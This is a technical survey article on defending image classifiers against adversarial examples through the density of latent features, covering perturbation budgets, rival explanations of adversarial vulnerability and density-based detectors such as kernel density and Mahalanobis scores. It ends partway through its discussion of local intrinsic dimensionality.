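# Defending against adversarial examples through density in latent space

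## What does it mean to defend a model through the density of its latent features?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that they could switch an image classifier's answer almost at will by making an imperceptible change to a photograph, and they got a series of different pictures classified as "ostrich". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as small but "intentionally worst-case". The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes such attacks as evasion, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model without interfering with its training.

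Many of the defences against these attacks rest on the idea that training shapes a model's behaviour on inputs like the training data but constrains it very little where training data were rare. If adversarial examples exploit those sparse regions, a defender can look for inputs whose internal features are unlike those seen in training, move the features back to denser regions, or train the model so that small changes to an input no longer move its features into sparse regions. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, found several works that locate adversarial examples in sparse regions of the training data, on the grounds that a few samples are not enough to determine an accurate boundary between classes.

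### A digit classifier and its features

One of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked sorts handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, each an image of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. It has two hidden layers of 200 units each and ten outputs, and it got 1.54% of the test images wrong. The attack brought its accuracy to zero with changes averaging about 0.065 per pixel. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors, and tripling the noise caused errors on only 4.3% of images.

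The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. In this example, the Euclidean (ℓ2) distance between the original digit and the altered one is about 0.065 × √784, or 1.8. Many papers instead use the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any one pixel. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget, so interpreting it requires knowing both the distance and ε.

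The network's second hidden layer turns each image x into a list of 200 numbers, φ(x). This list is a point in the latent space, the 200-dimensional space of all such lists. Training usually gathers the sevens in one part of the space and the ones in another, with a lot of nearly empty space around and between them.

Density is the probability per unit of volume near a point. Probability mass is the total probability of a region, or the density added up over its volume. People often confuse the two, which can cause large errors in 200 dimensions. A cube with sides of length 2 has 2²⁰⁰ times the volume of a unit cube, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Even if the density were only 10⁻⁶¹ throughout the larger cube, the cube would contain about 16% of the probability mass.

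The data manifold is the lower-dimensional surface on or near which natural data are assumed to lie. Most 784-pixel images look like static, and the ones that look like digits vary in comparatively few ways, such as slant and stroke width. An input on that surface is called on-manifold, and one away from it is called off-manifold. "Off-manifold" and "low-density" overlap but differ in meaning, though papers often treat them as synonyms. For example, a seven written in a rare style can be a genuine digit, and so on the manifold, but still lie where the training data were sparse.

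### The idea stated formally

Let p be the density of the training features in latent space and t a threshold. The low-density region R is the set of points z where p(z) < t. Let f be the classifier, and take a natural input x with true label y. The defence succeeds on x if

- f(x) = y and φ(x) lies outside R, and
- for every x′ within distance ε of x, either f(x′) = y or φ(x′) lies in R.

In words, the model must classify the clean input correctly and accept it, and it must reject as unfamiliar any perturbed version that it misclassifies. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines success the same way for any detector, meaning a model that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The requirement on clean inputs rules out a detector that rejects everything. Tramèr's definition doesn't mention density, which is a proposed means of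 meeting it. R helps only to the extent that misclassified inputs fall inside it.

Tramèr also proved that letting a model reject inputs adds less robustness than it seems to. A detector that is robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is equally robust at ε/2. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of that input for a point the detector accepts, and copies that point's label. This search is far too slow to use, but it shows that a spectacular claim about detection implies a spectacular claim about classification, and deserves the same suspicion.

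The true density p is unknown, so practical methods use the latent features to compute a density score that represents how familiar the input is. For example, *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) used a kernel density estimate over the training features of the predicted class.

Given a score, the simplest defense is to reject inputs that fall in R. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) motivates this with the example of a digit classifier, which must answer with some digit even when the picture contains none, unless a detector rejects the picture. Rejection leaves both the classifier and its features unchanged.

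Another approach changes φ by training the network so that each class forms a compact cluster, far from the others, and a small change to the input leaves the features inside the right cluster. Xiong and colleagues describe work of this kind by Pang and co-authors, which starts from the claim that the standard training loss leaves the features of a class thinly spread. Tighter clusters leave a larger volume of the latent space empty, but the training should make it harder for an attacker to move features into that empty space.

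The remaining approach is purification, which alters an input, or its hidden features, towards more likely values before the model classifies it. In *State-Reification Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2019) placed a small denoising network inside a larger one. They argued that later layers are trained on familiar hidden states, so moving an unusual state towards familiar ones should help those layers handle it. The theory behind the denoiser guarantees a move in the right direction only near the manifold, because training rarely samples points far away. For a similar reason, Meng and Chen's system purifies inputs close to the manifold and rejects those far from it.

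### An average over data and a worst case over perturbations

One can sum up the goal of this kind of defence as "minimising probability mass in rarely observed regions". The phrase is ambiguous, and its most literal reading describes something that is already true without any defence.

R is defined as the region where natural data have low density, so it holds little of their probability mass. If a defender sets t so that 1% of natural inputs fall in R, the mass of R is 1% however good or bad the network is. Lowering t reduces this mass but makes the model no safer, because an attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them from p, and can choose one that rarely occurs in natural data.

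Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, separated the quantities involved. With ℓ for the loss, a number that is high when the model is wrong:

- expected risk is the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over natural inputs;
- worst-case risk is the largest ℓ(f(x), y) over every input that can occur;
- adversarial risk is the average, over natural inputs x, of the largest ℓ(f(x′), y) for x′ within ε of x.

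Ordinary training and testing deal with expected risk. In a high-stakes system, one would like to control worst-case risk, but computing it means searching the whole input space. Adversarial risk, on which robust accuracy is based, is the workable compromise. It takes the worst loss that the perturbation budget allows around each natural input and averages these losses over the natural inputs.

How far apart can the average and the worst case be? As far as one likes. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, gave a classifier for real numbers that should separate positive from negative. It answers correctly on every irrational number and wrongly on every rational one. A number drawn at random from a continuous distribution is rational with probability zero, so the expected error is zero. Yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily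 close to it, and an attacker with any budget at all will win. (Mathematicians say that the rationals are "dense" in the reals. That sense of the word has nothing to do with probability density.)

Real networks behave similarly. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tests networks trained to distinguish pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On the median pair, test accuracy was 95.8%, and about 90% of test images had a successful adversarial perturbation. The paper then applies 2,000 random perturbations to each vulnerable image, each up to twice as long as the adversarial one. Only 0.17% of those images were misclassified even once. At ten times the length, about 41% were.

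Geometry explains much of the difference between random noise and an adversarial attack. Suppose a point lies at distance ε from a flat decision boundary, and noise is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 2ε around it. In n dimensions, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most ½ × (3/4)^(n/2). For a digit image with 784 pixels, this bound is about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁰. No practical amount of random testing is likely to find the error, but an attacker can reach it directly by following the gradient of the loss.

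A defence through density has to work even at the worst point within the perturbation budget around nearly every natural input. A low average rate of strange features is almost no evidence that it does.

### Attackers, and the usual baseline

Researchers can't compute the worst case exactly for large networks, so they run attacks and report the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly. An attack can miss errors, so this measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a loose one if the attack is weak.

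How well a density defence works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. An oblivious attack is made without regard to the defence. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) describes the standard case, in which the attacker knows the classifier's parameters but is unaware of the defence. (Uesato and colleagues use "oblivious" differently, for attackers with no direct access to the model.) An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Against a density detector, an adaptive attacker looks for an input that is misclassified and also scores as familiar, which is the failure that the formal definition rules out. In Meng and Chen's tests on MNIST, their system kept accuracy above 99% against nine of ten attacks whose designer did not know the defence's parameters. When they aimed an attack at the component that moves inputs back, every adversarial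 example got past the defence.

Adversarial training, the usual baseline for comparison, does not use density. It attacks the model during training and trains it on the results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated it as two nested searches. The inner search looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, taking repeated small steps along the gradient and returning to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. The outer search looks for the model parameters that keep this worst loss low on average. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 46% robust accuracy.

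That figure is now out of date. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a robust accuracy of 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The same model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, 5.9 points below the best model trained without regard to attacks. Adversarial training is still the basis of the competitive entries, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), and the leading recipe now adds large numbers of synthetic training images. RobustBench excludes defences that depend on randomness or optimisation when the model is run, because adaptive attacks so often break them. This rules out many purification methods.

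### What has to be true for density to help

For the approach to work against a determined attacker, four things have to hold.

1. *Adversarial inputs land in R.* Feinman and colleagues argued that they should. Moving along the data manifold can change what a picture truly shows, whereas an adversarial change leaves the true label alone, so it must push the input off the manifold. This is an intuition and not a proof, since a slightly more slanted seven is also a seven. Feinman and colleagues themselves allowed that the altered input might end up very near the manifold of the wrong class, where a density score may fail to expose it.

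2. *Density can be estimated there.* The estimate comes from training samples, and R is by definition where samples are scarce. Even exact knowledge of p might not be enough, given the mathematical phenomenon called concentration of measure.

3. *Natural inputs stay out of R.* Otherwise the detector rejects honest users, or purification alters inputs that needed no help. A stricter threshold catches more attacks and also turns away more of the unusual but genuine inputs.

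4. *The attacker cannot reach a dense region of the wrong class.* If a perturbation within the budget can carry the features of a seven into the middle of the ones, the input is misclassified and looks entirely familiar.

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies a classifier that gives an input the label of the nearest training point in latent space if that point lies within a distance τ, and otherwise answers "don't know". The attacker can move the features any distance, since small changes to an input can produce huge changes in a deep network's features, but only along a random direction. If the classifier must always answer, the attacker succeeds almost half the time for at least one class, however well separated the classes are. If it can answer "don't know", the attacker has to pass within τ of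 a training point from the wrong class. For a point at distance D, the chance of this shrinks roughly like (τ/D)ⁿ⁻¹ in n dimensions, so it soon becomes negligible as n grows. This protection depends entirely on the direction being random. Balcan and colleagues note that an attacker who can move the features anywhere clearly wins, and gradient-based attacks are designed to choose a direction.

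## Do adversarial inputs lie where training data are rare?

A density defence can only work if adversarial inputs fall in R, the part of latent space where training features were sparse. Researchers have disagreed about whether they do since the first papers on adversarial examples, partly because they were considering different spaces. An image can be very unusual in pixel space but have ordinary features in latent space.

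### Rival accounts

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples form pockets of extremely low probability, scattered so finely that one lies near almost every natural image. Their claim is about probability mass, so it does not imply the low-density assumption. A pocket can hold almost no mass because the density there is low or because the pocket is tiny. A tiny pocket in the middle of the sevens would almost never turn up in a test set, but the density inside it would be as high as anywhere among the sevens, so a density score would miss it. Tanay and Griffin separately objected that the account does not explain why training would create such pockets.

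Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving almost linearly. Take a linear score with n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. Shifting every input by ε, in whichever direction raises the score, raises it by εmn. With 784 pixels, an average magnitude of 0.05 and a shift of 0.1, the score rises by about 3.9, although no pixel has changed much. On this account, the direction of the change matters far more than the starting point, so adversarial inputs should fill broad regions rather than small pockets.

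Tanay and Griffin found the argument unconvincing, because the score of the unaltered image grows with n in the same proportion as the change caused by the perturbation. They enlarged MNIST threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers got 2.7% of the images wrong, and the perturbations that fooled them looked equally strong. They also constructed two classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. Moving an image to the classifier's boundary turns its right half grey, and a person would also consider that image borderline.

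In their own account, the boundary between two classes cuts through the data manifold and extends beyond it, where no training data constrain it. The boundary can therefore tilt until it runs almost alongside the data. If the data have variance 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁶ in another, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the thin direction changes only 0.2% of the classifications. But for a point one unit from the centre along the wide direction, the distance to the boundary drops from 0.99 to 0.16. The shortest route across the boundary moves this point about 0.15 in the thin direction, where the standard deviation of the data is 0.001. The altered point is therefore close to the original in Euclidean distance but about 150 standard deviations from the data.

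If adversarial inputs leave the training data along a direction in which the data vary little, a density score that accounts for that direction would almost certainly detect them. Tanay and Griffin worked out this explanation, based on a tilted decision boundary, for linear classifiers. In their experiments, weaker regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) tilted the boundary more and produced stronger adversarial examples.

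Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, state the sparse-region idea most directly, though for image space rather than latent space. Most of image space contains no training data, and networks have more parameters than they need, so many boundaries fit the data about equally well. These boundaries differ only in the empty regions, where some pass close to the data. To test this, the researchers generated unlabelled noise points around the training data and penalised steep changes in the network's output there. The boundary ended up further from the data, relative to the size of the images, than with the penalty alone. The network's behaviour in empty regions therefore affects how close the boundary comes to the data, but this doesn't show that every successful attack ends up in an empty region.

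Adversarial examples can exist even when the data have no thin directions. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) studies linear classifiers on data with a known correct rule, and counts only attacks that leave the input's true score unchanged. The vulnerable inputs form a tube around the classifier's boundary, and whether an input lies inside it does not depend on the density of the data. The simplest case is a round Gaussian cloud, which varies equally in every direction and so has no manifold for an attack to leave. Even in this case, the chance that a perturbation of fixed size succeeds approaches one as the number of dimensions grows, unless the classifier matches the correct rule perfectly. If the classifier is at 45° to the correct rule, an attack has to move a typical input only about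 1.4 standard deviations in a single direction, and the perturbed input is about as ordinary as the original.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) offered the explanation that is worst for density defences. As Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, models exploit patterns in the input that are predictive but brittle. These patterns correlate with the class in natural data, but people don't notice them, and a small change to the input can remove one or replace it with another. To make a network classify a picture of a dog as a cat, an attacker would add faint patterns that are predictive of cats in natural data. If this account is right, the network's features for the altered picture should resemble those for real cats, and a density score computed on those features would not flag the picture.

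### A dataset with a known manifold

Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of natural photographs is, which makes these accounts hard to test. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) avoided this problem in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* by building their own dataset. The dataset, FONTS, contains 28 × 28 images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. A program draws each image from a letter, a typeface and six transformation numbers, so the manifold is exactly the set of images it can draw. The program is also differentiable, so gradient descent can search for the drawable image closest to any given image.

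They trained small convolutional networks and attacked them by following the gradient, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1. For each adversarial image x′, they kept the letter and typeface fixed, looked for the transformation whose image π(x′) was nearest to x′, and measured the distance ‖x′ − π(x′)‖. This distance nearly equalled the full length of the perturbation, and π(x′) was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold almost at a right angle. If they had moved mostly along the manifold, the distance would have been short.

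Stutz and colleagues found the same pattern on EMNIST, a collection of real handwritten characters. They didn't know the manifold of these characters, so they approximated it with a flat space through the 50 nearest images. The only earlier experimental support they knew of came from the work on PixelDefend, a purification method, which found that adversarial images have low probability under the data distribution.

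They also explain why this should happen. A well-trained network has a loss close to zero all along the manifold near a natural image. If the loss is flat in every direction along the manifold, any slope must be perpendicular to it, so an attack that follows the gradient moves the image off the manifold.

The right angle between adversarial perturbations and the manifold is less useful to a defender than it seems, because random noise leaves the manifold at nearly the same angle. The six transformation numbers give a six-dimensional surface in a space of 784 dimensions. A perturbation in a random direction has on average 6/784 of its squared length along such a surface, so its component perpendicular to the surface is about 99.6% of its full length. For the 50-dimensional approximation, it is about 97%. Yet Szegedy and colleagues had already seen that noise rarely changes the classifier's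 answer. An input can therefore lie off the manifold without being adversarial, and the classifier gets most such inputs right.

Another obstacle to turning the measurement into a detector is that Stutz and colleagues had both the original image and its altered copy, while a real detector would see only the copy. They say that the finding cannot be used for detection.

### Errors on the manifold

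Stutz and colleagues then looked for adversarial examples that stay on the manifold by changing the numbers that encode an image rather than its pixels directly. If z is this code and dec is the program that draws the image from it, the attack searches for a small ζ that makes the classifier's loss on dec(z + ζ) as large as possible. The code z belongs to the generator and is not the classifier's φ(x). For FONTS, z holds the transformation numbers. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and a set of celebrity faces, they trained a separate generative network on each class so that the decoded image would still belong to that class.

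Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold in all four datasets, though these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. Errors on the manifold had also appeared in an earlier experiment on concentric spheres. The changes are meaningful to a person. For example, a handwritten 8 loses its tail, or a pullover loses its collar. Stutz and colleagues' definition requires that the classifier mislabels the changed input x′ while the original label y is still the most likely true label, that is, p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other label y′. Without this condition on y, an attacker could turn a 5 into a real 6 and count it as a success.

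Stutz and colleagues describe on-manifold adversarial examples as generalisation errors. An image on the manifold could have appeared in the test set, so a network that misclassifies it has made an ordinary mistake, which the attack found by searching. If this is right, anything that lowers test error should also reduce on-manifold errors. To check, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The link was close on FONTS and EMNIST and looser on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator matched the data less well. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed.

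More natural data therefore reduced errors on the manifold but had almost no effect on errors off it, which supports the idea that training leaves off-manifold behaviour unconstrained. There is also no particular reason to expect a density score to catch on-manifold errors. Some of them will be rare cases, such as a letter at an odd angle in an odd typeface, but the search on FONTS finds hard images whether they are likely or not.

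In tabular data, whether an adversarial input looks unusual depends a great deal on how the attacker made it, because an attacker can deliberately aim for the data manifold. Standard gradient attacks on records that mix numbers and categories tend to break the relationships between columns, so the results stand out as outliers. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record into a short code and rebuilds it. The attack alters the code and decodes the result. Across six datasets and three kinds of model, this produced far fewer outliers than attacking the record directly, provided that the autoencoder could rebuild ordinary records well.

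### The blank border of MNIST

Handwriting datasets have a quirk that makes attacks look easier to detect than they are on other datasets. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported that adversarial images put unusual weight on the last principal components. Principal component analysis rewrites an image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much natural images vary along each, so the last components are the directions in which natural images hardly vary. The unusual weight on these components looked like a general sign of an attack, and it is what one would expect from the tilted-boundary account.

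Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reproduced the effect on MNIST and traced most of it to border pixels. MNIST digits are centered, so the top two rows and the two columns at each side are blank 99.9% of the time. The last 74 of the 784 principal components consist almost entirely of these pixels and together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, which is rounding error. The attacks often changed border pixels because nothing in the algorithms kept them fixed. Most of the difference vanished when Carlini and Wagner left out the 74 components. On CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images.

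The same quirk is relevant to the EMNIST result, which Stutz and colleagues introduce by noting that some background pixels never change, so an image that alters one has zero probability. An attacker can avoid detection this way by leaving the background unchanged.

Carlini and Wagner also tested more directly whether attacks need the thin directions. They projected each MNIST image onto its leading components, turned the result back into an image, and gave that to a convolutional network, so the attacker could gain nothing from the discarded directions. With 25 or more components, the network still classified 99% of clean images correctly, but it was no harder to fool than a network without the projection. The projection did help a simpler, fully connected network, which took a change nearly three times as large to fool with 25 components as with all 784. Even so, that network was easier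 to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network. Attacks may well use thin directions where they are available, but on these networks they could succeed without them.

### When the features look more familiar than before

So far the evidence concerns pixels. Density defences mostly work with hidden features, and there the low-density assumption has a harder time.

A network's last hidden layer is meant to discard information. Images of the same kind of thing should have nearly the same features there, even if they differ in lighting, background and many other respects. The mapping φ from images to features therefore sends many images to the same neighbourhood, and nothing guarantees that all of them are natural. The network classifies an image using only these features, so a successful attack has to move them across the boundary into the wrong class. This leaves open whether they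 end up in the sparse region between the classes or where the wrong class's training data are dense.

Carlini and Wagner tested whether adversarial inputs lie where training data are rare, using the density score of Feinman and colleagues on the last hidden layer. Their 32-layer network classified 91.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For each image, they took the closest adversarial example found by an attack not designed to evade the detector. They scored the original against its own class and the adversarial copy against the class the network mistook it for, then compared the two scores.

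In 80% of cases, the adversarial copy had a higher density than the original, so any threshold that accepted the original would also accept the copy. This is surprising because the attack searched for the smallest change that would work, and such a change would be expected to leave the features in the gap, barely across the boundary.

On MNIST, the same score did detect the same attack. Carlini and Wagner left open why the datasets differed. Their networks are small and old, so the 80% figure may not hold for larger, newer ones. But the result still rules out the general claim that adversarial inputs have low-density features.

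### Slow learning in thin directions

*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) revisits the question of why training would leave a boundary so close to the data. It uses "on-manifold" for features that vary a lot across the data and "off-manifold" for features that vary little. In its example of a classifier for birds and insects, wing length varies widely and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. To get those cases right, the classifier also needs a feature that varies little, such as whether the animal has a beak.

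Gradient descent learns high-variance features much faster than low-variance ones, because steps small enough not to overshoot in the high-variance directions are far too small for the others. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, Haldar and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed in the low-variance directions scales with the square of the ratio between the two standard deviations. If wing length varies 100 times as much as the beak feature, the weight on the beak takes on the order of 10,000 times as long to settle. Training can appear finished long before that, because the loss is close to zero and the boundary separates the data. But the boundary still runs too close to the data in the low-variance direction.

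This account predicts that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, and that they occur only where the classes overlap on it. If wing length alone separated birds from insects, the features that the network learns quickly would give a robust boundary. The account can also explain why discarding useless dimensions fails to make networks robust, because the useful dimensions that remain still differ in variance. It also suggests why adversarial training works. Adding copies perturbed in every direction spreads the data along directions where they varied little, which speeds up learning in those directions.

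If slow learning is the cause, very long training on ordinary images should make a network robust. Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Clean accuracy levelled off early, and the loss was near zero after about ten epochs, but measured robust accuracy kept rising. It rose faster with an optimiser that adjusts its step size for each direction, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of ordinary training gave about 60% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, well above the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reached with adversarial training.

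The CIFAR-10 figure is doubtful because the attack behind it was weak, with only four steps from a single starting point. Training a network until its loss is almost zero also makes the gradients of the loss tiny, which can stall an attack that relies on them. Networks with batch normalisation, a very common component that rescales activations during training, showed no improvement, which Haldar and colleagues attribute to such networks preferring a different kind of boundary. The proofs about slow convergence don't depend on these results, but they cover only linear models, and the experiments are only modest evidence that the same mechanism explains the weakness of deep networks.

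### Strange combinations of familiar features

Stevinson and colleagues look for the cause of adversarial examples inside the network. Networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Because of the overlap, activating one concept slightly activates others. This interference seldom causes trouble on natural inputs, which contain only a few of the concepts at a time.

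Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents three concepts, with A in the direction (1, 0), B in the direction (0, 1) and C halfway between them at (0.71, 0.71). An input with 0.71 of A, 0.71 of B and no C produces the activation (0.71, 0.71), the same as a pure C, so the network classifies it as C. If A and B almost never occur together in natural data, the input is highly unusual even though its activation is ordinary.

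Stevinson and colleagues argue that attacks of this type will generally be off-manifold, because natural data don't activate concepts in the combinations that interference requires. In the example, however, measuring density in the crowded layer itself would help little, because compression has already merged the strange combination with a familiar one. A detector would have to operate at an earlier point, where the two still differ.

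Experiments by Stevinson and colleagues test the direction of attacks more than their density. In a synthetic task, a small linear network had to identify the class with the most evidence after compressing the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes. The researchers calculated the best possible attack from the arrangement of the class directions, and the attacks found by gradient search matched it closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the classes no longer interfered with one another, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks also transferred between networks with similar arrangements. They transferred in 98% of cases when the data forced the same arrangement on every network, and in 5% when the data left the arrangement free.

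The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and predicted how an attack would affect the classes it did not target. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89. With ten dimensions it was only 0.16. However, the two-dimensional network classified just 58.7% of clean images correctly, against 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, so the effect was strongest in a network too inaccurate for practical use. Strong weight decay, a standard form of regularisation, produced the same effect without a narrow layer, which is better evidence that the effect matters in practice. It reduced the network's effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude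 that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

### Which version survives

The assumption holds up best for the pixels of simple images with plain backgrounds, such as letters, digits and clothes, when the attacker does not try to stay on the manifold. There are good theoretical reasons to expect it to hold for photographs too, but adversarial photographs can be too close to the manifold for simple statistics to detect the difference. Carlini and Wagner compared 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images with natural ones, using a standard test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. On raw pixels, the test could not distinguish the two sets.

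At the last hidden layer, the assumption held for MNIST and failed for CIFAR-10. Earlier layers have discarded less of the image, so they may retain more of what makes an adversarial image unusual. Carlini and Wagner trained a detector on activations from near the start of their CIFAR-10 network, using examples of the same attack it would be tested on. It caught 81% of the adversarial images and wrongly flagged 28% of the clean ones. Activations at that depth therefore contain some trace of the attack, but a detector with so many false alarms is of little use. A trace that a trained network can detect also need not show up as low density.

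None of this constrains an attacker who stays on the data manifold. Stutz and colleagues found errors on the manifold for every dataset they tried, and these errors reliably became rarer only when the classifier generalised better.

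## How is density measured in a latent space, and what do detectors report?

Detectors measure density in a latent space with scores that need far less data than dividing the space into cells and counting the training points in each. Counting is infeasible because cutting each of 200 dimensions in half already gives 2²⁰⁰ cells, nearly all of them empty. The four scores that recur in this work are kernel density, Mahalanobis distance, local intrinsic dimensionality and nearest-neighbour distance.

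Turning a score into a detector requires a threshold, often set so that 95% of natural inputs pass. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, most papers report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores as less familiar than a randomly chosen natural one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

### Kernel density

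The kernel score adds up how close an input's features are to the training features of the class that the network predicted. For an input x with predicted class t, Feinman and colleagues compute

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ of class t, and φ(x) is the activation of the last hidden layer. A training image with the same features as x adds 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. The detector rejects x if K(x) falls below the threshold.

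The density estimate depends heavily on σ, the width of the kernel. A narrow kernel leaves gaps between the training points, while a wide one hides real gaps. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) tuned the width for several networks and chose 3.79 for MNIST and 0.26 for CIFAR-10. In the formula above, a training image at distance 1 adds 0.93 at the larger width and about 4 × 10⁻⁷ at the smaller one, so a width that suits one network can be useless on another.

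Feinman and colleagues tracked the density score while an attack altered MNIST digits in small steps. The density under the true class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the network's prediction changed. To catch inputs that density misses, they also measured uncertainty by running the network 50 times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and recording how much the output varied.

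### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, although a class may vary a lot in one direction and barely at all in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each direction in standard deviations. Suppose the features of a class have mean (0, 0) and standard deviations of 2 along the first axis and 0.2 along the second. The point (3, 0) is then at Mahalanobis distance 3/2 = 1.5 from the mean, and the point (0, 1) is at 1/0.2 = 5. The second point is much more unusual for this class, even though its Euclidean distance from the mean is only a third as large.

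Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a detector. Their score is

M(x) = max over c of −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the mean feature vector of the training images in class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. To estimate Σ, they subtract each image's class mean from its features and pool the results. M(x) is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, so the two points in the example score −2.25 and −25. If every class really is a Gaussian cloud with covariance Σ, M(x) ranks inputs by their log density under the nearest class.

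Lee and colleagues justify modeling the features as Gaussian by pointing out that, if they were Gaussian with a covariance shared across classes, the correct class probabilities would have exactly the form that the network's output layer computes. This is weak evidence, because the output layer has the same form however the features are distributed. Sharing one covariance matrix across classes also has a practical motive. With 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and an estimate from fewer than 513 images can't be inverted. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, has only 500 training images per class. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) makes the same point about datasets with rare classes, and pools the covariance for that reason.

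Lee and colleagues compute the score at several layers of the network, not just the last hidden layer, and take a weighted sum. They fit the weights by logistic regression on examples labelled natural or adversarial, so this version needs attack samples for calibration. Before scoring an input, they also shift it slightly in the direction that raises its score, because this separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones more clearly.

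The Mahalanobis score works better than its assumptions would suggest. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, traced its success to directions in which features hardly vary. In a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, a simple classifier that used only the nine directions of highest variance in latent space got 94.1% of images right, the same as with all 512. With the other 503, it got 20.5%. But the distance in those 503 directions separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUC of 94%, as good as the full distance, while the top nine gave 88%. Images from a simple gradient attack also varied unusually widely in the 503 low-variance directions.

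A Mahalanobis detector therefore relies mostly on directions that the classifier barely uses. These are the latent-space counterpart of the thin directions in pixel space. A score based on the network's outputs can miss changes along them entirely, because a change in the features that the output weights map to zero leaves every output the same.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance from a point. If the data fill a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in 2² = 4 times as many neighbours. If they fill a solid block, it takes in 2³ = 8 times as many. The exponent is the dimension. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁, …, r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

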